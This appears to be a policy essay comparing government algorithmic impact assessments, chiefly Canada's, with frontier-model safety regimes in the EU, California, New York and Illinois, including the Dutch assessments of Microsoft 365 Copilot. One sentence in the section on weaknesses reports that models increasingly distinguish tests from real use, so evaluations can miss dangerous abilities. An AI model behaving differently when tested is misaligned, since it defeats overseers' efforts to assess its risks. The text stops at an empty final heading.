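# Lessons from government algorithmic impact assessments for assessing general-purpose and frontier AI

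## Government questionnaires and frontier-model risk assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of an automated system's likely effects on people, usually completed by the agency that will use the system. Officials answer set questions about the planned system, and their answers produce a risk grade. The grade determines the agency's duties, such as consulting an outside expert or leaving the final decision to a person. Canada's federal government launched such a scheme in 2019. Dutch, American and EU authorities have since written similar rules, though not all of these produce a grade.

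AI companies, and more recently legislators, have set up a different kind of assessment for the most capable AI models. These assessments cover the model itself, regardless of how people go on to use it, and focus on severe harms such as a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. As with the government questionnaires, an organisation examines its own technology, assigns it a risk level, and accepts duties that depend on that level.

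Canadian departments have had to complete AIAs since April 2020, so researchers can study how these assessments work in practice as well as in principle. The rules for frontier models are newer. Some have not yet taken effect, and legislators can still change them easily.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

The idea of an impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), a US federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that significantly affects the human environment. The public may comment on the statement. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) highlights that agencies had to respond formally to every comment, including those that did not fit their plans.

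*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues from the same history that who can demand answers from whom matters more than what a report must contain. Under NEPA, developers appealed regulators' rulings, community advocates sued regulators, and new organisations formed to bring cases. They did not win every ruling, but the procedure gave them something to organise around.

The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, carried the method over to algorithms in April 2018. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed that a public agency should do five things:

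- assess its own existing and planned automated decision systems for unfairness, bias and other harms;
- arrange for outside researchers to review the systems over time;
- tell the public about the systems and the assessments before it acquires anything;
- invite comments and answer open questions;
- give affected people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

They wanted all of this to start before the agency signed a contract, while elected officials could still object. They also wanted it to cover systems an agency had not bought. The data-analysis company Palantir had given the New Orleans police its platform for free, which made the system less visible to the city council than a purchase would have.

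Only the first item on the list is a self-assessment; the other four are meant to let others see, challenge or overturn it. Reisman and colleagues drew this contrast with the data protection impact assessment in EU privacy law, which organisations need not publish and which has no built-in review by outside researchers. Governments have generally adopted the self-assessment more readily than the other four.

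### The Canadian AIA

The Treasury Board of Canada is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* briefly defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include approving a benefit, admitting someone to the country and launching an investigation into someone's conduct.

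The directive dates from 4 March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since 1 April 2020. Officials began drafting it in October 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. That was about six months before AI Now published its proposal, so the Canadian tool did not derive solely from the American one. The Treasury Board has amended the directive several times, most recently on 24 June 2025, when its staff also added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts to the questionnaire.

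The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures against them. The risk questions cover, among other things, why the department wants to automate, who developed the system, whether the algorithm can explain its outputs, how long the effects of a decision last and whether they can be reversed, and what personal information the system uses. If a department wants software that reads benefit applications and recommends approval or refusal to an officer, an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, must normally ensure that the assessment is done. The official guidance recommends a team with mixed expertise, since few people could answer every question alone.

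The answers on risk add up to a raw impact score, and the answers on safeguards add up to a mitigation score, which can reduce the total somewhat. The result falls into one of four impact levels, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still shape the system, and again before the system goes live, to check that the answers match what was built. It then publishes the second version on the government's open-data portal in English and French, and must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

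Under the April 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system's level determines what review, human involvement and approval it needs. A Level I system needs no outside review and may decide cases without direct human involvement. For a Level IV system, the department must as a rule consult at least two qualified experts and publish their review or a summary of it, a human must make the final decision, and the Treasury Board must approve the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that expert review starts at Level II. Of the elements on AI Now's list, the directive includes self-assessment, publication, some outside review and a duty to tell people how they can contest a decision. The 2023 text has no public comment period and does not require anyone to reply to critics of an assessment.

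### Three other government instruments

The Canadian AIA is the most useful of the government instruments to study because it has questions, a grade, and duties that depend on the grade, and departments must publish the result. Each of the others leaves out or changes part of this design.

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021. It guides a discussion among people from different professions about why an organisation wants an algorithm, what goes into it, how staff will use it and which fundamental rights it affects. Participants record their reasons in writing but, unlike users of the Canadian questionnaire, do not receive an overall score.

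In April 2025, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget set out a single category of "high-impact" AI for US federal agencies. It covers uses that serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on a person's rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, agencies must test these systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use them and, where appropriate, offer human review and appeal.

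Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services and firms that use AI for credit scoring or insurance risk to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment of certain high-risk systems. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) describes this as a self-assessment that ends in a filled-in template for a national authority. The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed high-risk duties of this kind to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives this as one of two new dates.

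### Models without a fixed use

The questions in all four government instruments are about a known task that an agency has in mind. A general-purpose model does not come with such a task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review supported by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A large language model is the standard example. The same model can draft letters for a benefits office, mark school essays and help a chemist plan a synthesis.

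A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Because that level changes, lawmakers have looked for something they can count. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer.

A model is what training produces; a system is a model together with the interface, data and instructions that make it a usable product. The developer trains and supplies the model, while the deployer puts a system to use. In government AIAs, the deployer normally answers the questions. It knows what it wants the system for but may know little about the model inside. A frontier developer can examine the model directly but cannot list what its customers will do with it.

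Developers have therefore turned to capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, whether or not anyone intended it. One might measure how much a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of that sort.

### The frontier regimes in December 2026

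Companies themselves wrote the first rules for acting on such tests. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing severe risks from its models and acting on the results. Many frameworks use capability thresholds: if a model shows a stated ability, the developer promises stronger safeguards, such as tighter protection of the model's files against theft. When releasing a new model, developers also commonly publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. They add that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

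The European Commission published the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Signatories write a safety framework, assess each such model against it, and report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put it on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

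California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only one of the three American state laws to have taken effect. It requires frontier developers to maintain and publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November. According to the National Law Review, any frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical incidents, normally within 72 hours. Only developers with revenue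 above $500 million must also register, publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. These larger developers must also send the state regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, currently every quarter. This requirement covers models that the public may never see. The Canadian directive has no equivalent, and it excludes systems that departments use only for research and experimentation.

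Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds independent compliance audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing an approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends that approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

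No federal statute supersedes these laws. There was still no comprehensive federal legislation on 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The White House accord that six technology companies joined in September is a nonbinding pledge, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. That could change in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three states have enacted. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

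### The two families side by side

| | Government AIAs | Frontier-model regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The agency that will use the system | The developer that trains the model |
| What is assessed | One system in a known use, often a type of administrative decision | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, across uses nobody has listed |
| When | Before the system goes live; in Canada at the start of design, again before launch, and at later reviews | Mostly around the release of a new or substantially changed model; in New York also quarterly for internal use |
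| Who reads the result | In Canada, anyone; under Article 27, a national authority | The public reads frameworks and system cards; the EU AI Office and New York's regulator receive further reports |
| What follows | Duties the government has set in advance: in Canada, expert review, human decisions and senior approval according to level | Safeguards the developer has promised at each threshold, plus legal duties to publish and report |

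The last row does not show a difference in who writes the questions and sets the duties. In Canada, Treasury Board staff write the questions, the Treasury Board sets the duties, and a department supplies the answers. A frontier developer supplies the answers and also largely writes its own questions and duties. The new state laws limit this freedom only slightly. New York's, for example, lists subjects that a framework must address, such as mitigation measures, deployment decisions and third-party evaluation, but the developer still chooses its thresholds.

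### Two reasons for caution

Government AIAs mainly assess harm that a decision does to a person, such as when an officer wrongly refuses someone a benefit. The Canadian questionnaire also covers a decision's effects on communities and ecosystems. Frontier regimes address rarer and much larger harms. According to CBS News, the Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident, or of property damage above a set sum.

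A department can learn from experience with a benefits system, which may handle thousands of cases. Some claimants will appeal, and the department can count its mistakes if it looks for them. Nobody can wait for a handful of engineered epidemics to find out whether a capability threshold was too high. A method that works tolerably for frequent, visible, correctable errors may therefore fail for catastrophes, and its record in government would give little warning of that.

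The other reason is competition. A government's policy binds its own agencies, and an agency that spends an extra year on testing will not lose its claimants to a rival department. A developer that holds a model back may lose customers to one that does not, and its competitors can read whatever it publishes about its tests. Agencies do face other pressures. According to FedScoop, the US Office of Refugee Resettlement received hundreds of child-safety notices a day, blamed a staff shortage for its backlog, and turned to AI to help clear it. However, an agency in that position does not risk its existence by being careful.

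It is also not clear that fines restore the balance. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, but even $3 million is only 0.6% of the annual revenue threshold for a large company. Good behaviour by departments under a binding policy would therefore tell us little about companies, though departments' failures would be more informative. If officials give incomplete answers or settle on a convenient grade even without competitors, developers who do have competitors will probably do the same unless somebody checks.

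### Three suspected weaknesses

Fixed questions may be the most visible weakness of government questionnaires. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian AIA as a checklist-style impact assessment, and Russo Botero and Scott warn that a closed questionnaire, without discussion of the particular setting, encourages officials to tick boxes. A questionnaire can only find the harms its writers thought of. Developers run the same risk when they test for a standing list of dangerous capabilities. They also face a problem that government departments do not have with forms, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even a well-chosen test could miss a dangerous ability.

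Nearly all government questionnaires and frontier-model risk assessments rely on self-reporting. The party under assessment supplies the answers and the evidence, and it usually wants the project to go ahead. Even if it doesn't lie, it may describe the system narrowly, leave out an awkward test, or not know the answer. AI Now's proposal addressed this problem with outside researchers, public comment and a right of challenge. The practical question is how much of that remains in the rules that governments and companies have adopted.

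When duties are tied to a risk level, every later step depends on one judgement. Tying duties to risk spares trivial systems heavy procedure, and few departments would accept the process otherwise. But a department that wants to avoid Treasury Board approval has a reason to rate its system Level III rather than Level IV, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that it remains just below a threshold. If the risk is judged too low, the safeguards that might have exposed the error do not apply.

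## Deciding what to assess

A department that wants to assess a general-purpose AI tool can examine the model, the system or the use. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, the model is the OpenAI language model that writes the text. The system is the software Microsoft built around that model, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and can search each customer's emails, calendars and documents, as PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* explains. A use is what somebody does with the system, such as writing an invitation or picking out the main points of a benefit claim.

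Each choice leaves something out. Testing the model can show that it invents facts, but not that the vendor stores employees' prompts for years or that a department never restricted access to its personnel files. Assessing the system can uncover both of those problems, but not whether anyone will lose a benefit because of a bad summary. Assessing one use can answer that question, but only for uses that somebody has named, and a department with a hundred uses would have to investigate the same product a hundred times.

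### The Canadian scope test

The Canadian directive attaches its duties to an "automated decision system", which sounds like a choice of the system. In practice, the purpose of the system largely determines whether a department must complete an AIA. The Government of Canada's scope guide sets five conditions, and the directive applies only if a system meets all of them:

- a department covered by the directive uses it (the directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency);
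- the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since;
- it makes or supports an administrative decision;
- it replaces or assists human judgement;
- it is in production, which means that it affects real clients, even if only in a pilot.

The third condition is broad. A system supports a decision if it gives an officer a score, recommendation, summary or other information at any point in the process, so a department cannot avoid the directive by leaving the final decision to a person. The fourth condition excludes mechanical work. For example, if a regulation limits a programme to adults, turning away applicants under 18 involves no judgement, even when software does it. Whether the directive applies does not depend on the type of technology. A simple set of rules that staff wrote from experience can fall under it, while a large language model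 may not.

The guide also lists examples, and several of them form close pairs:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Summarising a client's information so that an officer can determine eligibility | Summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine defined | Sorting applications by age or province, using rules set in law |
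| Filtering job applicants' CVs to choose people for interview | Drafting documents and brainstorming, where nobody's rights are affected |

### One assistant, two kinds of work

A general-purpose assistant can do both tasks in the first row of the table without any change to its software. Suppose a benefits department gives one to all its staff. On Monday an eligibility officer uses it to draft a memo about an office move. On Tuesday the same officer pastes in a claimant's employment history and asks which parts matter under the programme's rules. The directive covers only Tuesday's use, because the output then supports an administrative decision, assists the officer's judgement and affects a client.

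The guide's examples are activities, but an AIA has to describe a system, so the department must decide what the system includes. If it assesses the whole assistant, it has to answer questions such as "can the effects be reversed?" for everything from memos to benefit refusals, and the most serious use would presumably set the grade. If it assesses only the assistant as used by eligibility officers, it can answer these questions, but only if someone knows about that use. The Canadian procedure assumes a project with a design phase and a launch, whereas the officer just opened a program that was already on the computer.

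A department-wide licence can escape assessment because the department acquires the assistant for drafting, editing and general research, which are out of scope. Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT agency, has built an assistant of this kind for unclassified work, and more than 20 departments use it. The agency's *CANChat* page lists tasks including writing emails and memos, summarising long reports, preparing agendas and producing Excel formulas. The page does not mention an AIA, and none of these tasks clearly calls for one. But whether summarising falls under the directive depends on what the employee asks the tool to summarise.

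### The Copilot notice and the pay assistant

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice* sets the federal government's rules for Microsoft's browser chatbot. It is a good test of whether anyone asks how a general-purpose tool will be used when the government adopts it. Before an institution switches the chatbot on, it must activate a data-protection setting, enable the tool in the Edge browser's sidebar and make employees log in with government identities. Employees may use the tool only for unclassified information and should follow the government's general guide to generative AI. The Secretariat may audit which institutions have enabled it.

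The notice does not call for an AIA. Its list of related policy instruments includes standards on IT use and a notice on collecting public personal information, but not the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive still applies to any use that meets its five conditions, but the notice is written for the people who manage desktop computers, who have no particular reason to know how benefit officers reach decisions. AI Now wanted agencies to start an assessment before acquiring a system, but departments have no purchase to prompt one, because the chatbot comes with a licence that Shared Services Canada has already bought.

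The limit to unclassified information should keep most client files out of the chatbot. But that limit is about confidentiality, and it will not help where the government clears a tool for more sensitive material. In May 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* made a translation tool the default for routine internal work. The notice permits material up to Protected B, a marking that covers much sensitive personal information. It requires a professional translator to review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. If an officer translates a claimant's letter before deciding the claim, the translation is for neither group. But the directive would probably cover it, because it is information that a system presents to an officer during a decision.

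On 27 March 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, published an AIA for its Compensation Virtual Assistant. According to the department's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), compensation advisors use the tool to search collective agreements, directives and pay-rate bulletins. It writes a structured summary with links to the original documents so that advisors can resolve pay cases faster. The people affected are public servants, whom the directive protects just as it protects members of the public.

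An advisor could paste the same collective agreement into a general assistant and ask the same question. The two tools might well give similar answers, and an error in either could leave someone underpaid. The department assessed the Compensation Virtual Assistant because it had a name, a team and a launch date. It had also assessed a related prototype, an assistant for reducing the backlog of pay cases, which Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rated Level II while it was still in design. An organisation that builds a specialised tool therefore does more paperwork than one that lets its staff make do with a general tool, even though the general tool is probably riskier to use this way, since the specialised one at least searches approved documents and links to them.

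### The case for assessing only uses

There is still a good argument for the Canadian choice. The harm an office assistant can do depends on where its output goes. If it leaves a paragraph out of a summary of a news article, a colleague is slightly less well informed, but if it leaves one out of a claimant's medical history, the claimant may lose an income. The model is the same in both cases, so testing the model alone can't distinguish them. Unlike the model's developer, the officials who run a benefit know who applies for it, which facts matter and how appeals work.

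Departments can also put only so much effort into assessments. If they had to complete the full Canadian AIA before anybody could use a chatbot to draft an email, they would soon start filling in the form without thinking, and would do the same for systems that decide immigration cases. The guide similarly excludes research and experimentation to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging them from exploring new technology. It suggests voluntary compliance for AI systems outside the directive, which remain subject to privacy and security rules.

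But the argument for assessing uses works only for harm that arises from the use. Some harm comes with the product however an employee uses it. A vendor that collects too much data about its users, for example, also collects it from an employee who is only writing invitations. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not submit that use for assessment. For the severe harms that frontier regimes address, assessing declared uses would miss most of the danger, so somebody has to assess the model itself.

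### What the developer must pass on

Frontier developers test a model before anyone has specified a use for it, so department-wide licences do not create the same gap. The researchers Relins and Birks argue that government AIAs, too, should depend on the model rather than on how it is packaged. But a developer's tests can only help a benefits department if the department receives the results and they are relevant to the decisions it makes.

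The EU AI Act tries to solve this by dividing the duties along the supply chain. With Copilot, OpenAI develops the model, Microsoft provides the system and a ministry deploys it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model developer must keep technical documentation and make it available to authorities and to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that those companies must receive enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the required information, starting with the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of systems that can incorporate it and the acceptable use policies.

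For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act also requires a deployer to use the information it receives from the system's provider when it carries out a data protection impact assessment. A deployer that is a public authority must also check that the system appears in an EU database, and may not use the system if it does not. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out both duties. Under Article 27, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the deployer must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, describing the intended use, how often it will use the system and over what period.

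On paper this division is better than either the Canadian one or the frontier one, because each party is responsible for what it can observe. But the second link exists only for high-risk systems, and a general office assistant is not normally one. A ministry that licenses such an assistant does not build anything with the model, so it has no right under Article 53 to the developer's documentation either. It has to rely on what the vendor chooses to publish or agrees to in a contract. If its officers start using the assistant for benefit decisions, the ministry may also have more duties than it expected. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* points out that a deployer can become a provider under the Act, and this could happen to a ministry that gives a general tool a high-risk purpose.

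### The Dutch assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Dutch government chose to assess the system. In 2024, it commissioned a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft 365 Copilot through SLM Rijk, the justice ministry team that manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. A DPIA reviews risks to personal data, and EU privacy law requires one for risky processing. The consultancy Privacy Company carried out the assessment and also worked on one for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools. The results came out in December 2024 and listed four high risks and six low ones, according to PONT Data&Privacy.

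Three of the high risks came from Microsoft's lack of openness about the data it collects on how people use Copilot. *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the municipalities' information security service, summarises them. Microsoft gave incomplete and incomprehensible answers when users asked for the data it held about them. It did not publish exactly which kinds of personal data it collected. It could also keep the data for as long as a user remained a customer, plus 180 days, which might exceed ten years for a long-serving employee. Keeping data that long made it more likely that someone could identify the people behind pseudonymous records.

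The fourth high risk was that Copilot would produce false or incomplete statements about people. Microsoft warned under each answer that the text might be unreliable, but the assessors thought users would still miss mistakes too often. They believed the chat format encouraged misplaced trust. Microsoft claimed Copilot's answers were becoming more reliable, but did not show customers its measurements.

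A model developer's tests for dangerous capabilities would have missed the first three risks, because those risks concerned Microsoft's records and not the model. A department assessing one use would probably have missed them too, because it would have needed technical investigators to discover what data left its computers. For the 2025 update of the SURF assessment, Privacy Company intercepted network traffic from Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in browsers, and found 208 types of telemetry event (automatic reports that software sends about its own operation). PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes this work and gives the length of the assessment as 217 pages. The assessors also tested accuracy. When they asked Copilot about international data transfers, it suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles,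 but all five cited the same article in the test files.

SLM Rijk also tried to look beyond privacy. Its *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) reports that it began a FRAIA, the Dutch assessment of fundamental rights, to gain experience with the method, even though the law did not require one. The team stopped before finishing, after finding the FRAIA less suitable for a general-purpose system, and decided to look for additional methods and for guidance from the EU AI Office and the national regulator. This is unusually direct evidence that a government questionnaire designed for a known algorithm does not transfer easily to a general-purpose tool.

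Assessments designed for government algorithms may still be workable for general-purpose AI. Algorithm Register's *Microsoft CoPilot*, an entry in the Dutch public register of government algorithms, lists both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for Copilot as a general chatbot. The organisation using Copilot has guidelines that forbid staff to enter internal or confidential information. Perhaps a FRAIA becomes manageable once an organisation has ruled out most of the uses that could harm anyone, because this leaves the assessor much less to assess.

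### What Microsoft changed

In December 2024, SLM Rijk told government organisations that they could not yet use Copilot in compliance with privacy law, although limited pilots could continue. It also opened talks with Microsoft, which promised in a letter that by 4 April 2025 it would give SLM Rijk more detailed categories of the data it processed, along with the purposes and typical retention periods. Microsoft also promised to look into ways for customers to check the accuracy of Copilot's statements about people. Jet de Ranitz, a public sector lead at Microsoft, later wrote that the company had addressed all the specific observations before the deadline (de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*).

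The assessors accepted part of that claim. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) found no remaining high risks, two medium ones and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data and the retention of pseudonymous usage data for 18 months. PPC Land reports that Microsoft had expanded its documentation and explained why some fields in its answers to users were empty. Microsoft had also promised interface changes to encourage users to check answers, but had not yet made them. It had added a "Workplace Harms" filter, meant to stop Copilot from passing judgement on employees, and published four sentences about the filter's purpose.

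*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that a further reassessment in 2026 left two medium risks. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, and his summary is understandably more positive than the assessors' earlier one. Still, Microsoft did make changes. A single municipality probably could not have achieved as much with its own questionnaire, and this may be the best argument for assessing a product centrally.

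### A shared assessment with a short one for each use

The obvious way to combine the approaches is to assess the product once, thoroughly, and then ask each department to briefly assess each use that could affect someone's rights. The Dutch arrangement already resembles this. De Ranitz describes the central DPIA as support for organisations that must still do their own DPIAs for specific processing. Privacy Company likewise leaves each educational organisation to decide which work and learning tasks it can permit Copilot for.

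The second step matters because advice based on the product alone can be too strict for some uses. The central assessment advised, in short, against using Copilot until Microsoft had fixed the problems. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, the municipalities' security service, added the words "for processing personal data", since a municipality could safely use the tool to write about a local event, for instance. After the risk ratings fell, the danger was that an organisation would read a better rating as permission for every use. Privacy Company warned that the risks rated low are low only if organisations take the recommended measures, such as blocking access to the Bing search engine and monitoring the quality of the work.

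Deployers can use the findings of a shared assessment, but they are still responsible for reaching their own conclusion. The municipality of Haarlemmermeer pointed to the four known risks when it asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice on using Copilot. The authority replied that Microsoft's lack of openness did not release the municipality from its own duties, and advised it not to start until it had taken further measures, as Security.NL's *Haarlemmermeer moet extra maatregelen nemen voor gebruik Copilot* reports.

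I would expect the combination to close most of the gap for government use, on two conditions.

The first is that the shared part covers more than privacy. A DPIA does not cover whether summaries are less accurate for claimants who write in a second language, and the FRAIA that might have covered this remained unfinished. Governments could at least share the cost of a broader assessment. At present they repeat even the privacy work. In February 2026 two Danish agencies, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, completed their own 245-page assessment of the same product, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse*.

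The second condition is that somebody notices when a new use begins. A short form doesn't help if the eligibility officer does not know that a new task requires one. According to Security.NL's *Minister*, the Dutch benefits agency UWV addressed this in its 2026 pilot of Copilot Chat by prohibiting any use that involves case files or individual people, and by limiting access to employees who had passed a basic AI course. The prohibition sets almost the same boundary as the Canadian scope test, but employees learn about it before they open the tool.

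Technical limits would be more dependable than instructions. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst passes on the assessors' advice to withhold Copilot licences from accounts with access to sensitive data, such as personnel records, and to check logs for compliance with internal policy. Canada could do something similar with a small addition to its Copilot notice, which already requires institutions to change settings before they switch the chatbot on. The notice could also require them to identify the teams that make administrative decisions and withhold the tool from those teams until they have completed an AIA for their intended use. Later changes to a system can also trigger a new assessment, but people can start using a general assistant for a new purpose without any change to the system.

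## Finding the risks when the uses are not known

After deciding what to assess, Canadian officials look for risks by answering the AIA's fixed questions, and they notice a risk when their system fits a description on the form. The method is quick and treats every department alike, but it misses harms the form's writers did not think of, and it fails when the person filling in the form does not know an answer. Missing answers are probably the bigger problem for a general-purpose model.

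### What Canadian officials have to answer

GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions as revised that spring. Officials describe the administrative decision and tick the areas it concerns, such as social assistance, immigration, licences, hiring or criminal investigations. They then estimate how seriously the decision could affect the rights, dignity, health and income of clients (the people the decision is about). They also answer questions about the data, including its security classification, the origin of the training data and possible bias.

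The table shows how fully two organisations could answer some of these questions. One is a benefits department that has bought software to recommend approving or refusing claims. The other is a company that has trained a general-purpose model and sells access to it.

| Question, in short | Benefits department | Developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Which administrative decision will the system make or support? | Knows | Cannot answer, because customers choose |
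| Will the system decide alone or assist an officer? | Knows | Cannot answer, because customers may do either |
| Are the effects reversible, and how long could they last? | Can estimate from past appeals | Cannot answer |
| How much could the decision affect clients' economic interests? | Can estimate from the size of the benefit | Cannot answer |
| Which clients would suffer the worst effects? | Can estimate, because it knows who applies | Can only guess from general patterns |
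| What share of clients will the system apply to? | Knows | Cannot answer |
| How sensitive is the input data? | Knows | Cannot answer, because customers choose the inputs |
| Do the training and test data represent the clients? | Knows the clients but not the data | Knows the data but not the clients |
| Does the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination? | Depends on the developer | Can answer in part |
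| Who collected the training data? | Depends on the developer | Knows |

The developer lacks some of the information needed to answer the questions about the decision, its impact and the data. According to the Government of Canada, these questions account for 115 of the 169 risk points a system can receive.

Neither organisation can tell on its own whether the data represent the clients. The form has an option for software from a private supplier, but it seems designed for fairly traditional software. One question is whether the model is "generative", a word most people now associate with chatbots, but the two examples in brackets are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes. Both are statistical methods for sorting things into categories, and both are much older than large language models.

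One question on the form does fit general-purpose tools well. It requires officials to describe how they will confine the system to the client needs they have identified. This may be the most important question for an office assistant, but it takes only a few sentences of free text to answer, and a department could easily do so by citing its staff guidelines.

### When the answer is unknown

The Government of Canada instructs officials who do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. Officials who do not know whether a decision's effects are reversible would presumably tick "reversible", and those who do not know how it might affect people's rights would tick "little to no impact". A few questions, including those on representative data and biased training data, have an "unsure" option and a box for the reason, but the questions about how badly a decision could hurt someone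 do not.

Suppose two departments buy the same benefits software. The first investigates what happens after a wrong refusal, finds that some claimants lose their homes before an appeal succeeds, and ticks "difficult to reverse". The second doesn't investigate and ticks "reversible". The first department gets a higher score and perhaps stricter duties. The second department's form looks the same as one from a department that investigated and found nothing, unless its staff admit in a text box that they did not know. The rule therefore gives departments an incentive not to investigate.

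One reason to choose the lowest option for unknown answers is that many answers do not exist yet at the first assessment, early in the design phase. If every unknown answer earned the highest score, a rough idea for a harmless tool might come out as Level IV. The rule is also cautious for questions about safeguards, because it gives a department no credit for protection it cannot confirm. But the rule still applies at the second assessment, before launch, when officials should know more and "we don't know" should be a warning.

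For a general-purpose model, more time won't supply the missing answers, because new uses keep appearing. No rule requires a developer to complete the Canadian form. By a rough calculation, one that did so knowing everything about its project, system and algorithm, but nothing about the decisions, clients or data, could score at most 54 out of 169, or 32%, assuming the lowest options carry no points. That is Level II, "moderate impact", even if the model could help someone carry out a large cyberattack.

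A better rule would be to record unknown answers as unknown, publish how many there are, and give them the highest score from the second assessment onwards. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) similarly advise model developers to keep track of important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. A risk stays on such a list until someone has dealt with it, instead of being dropped because it received a low score.

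### A classroom test with 38 students

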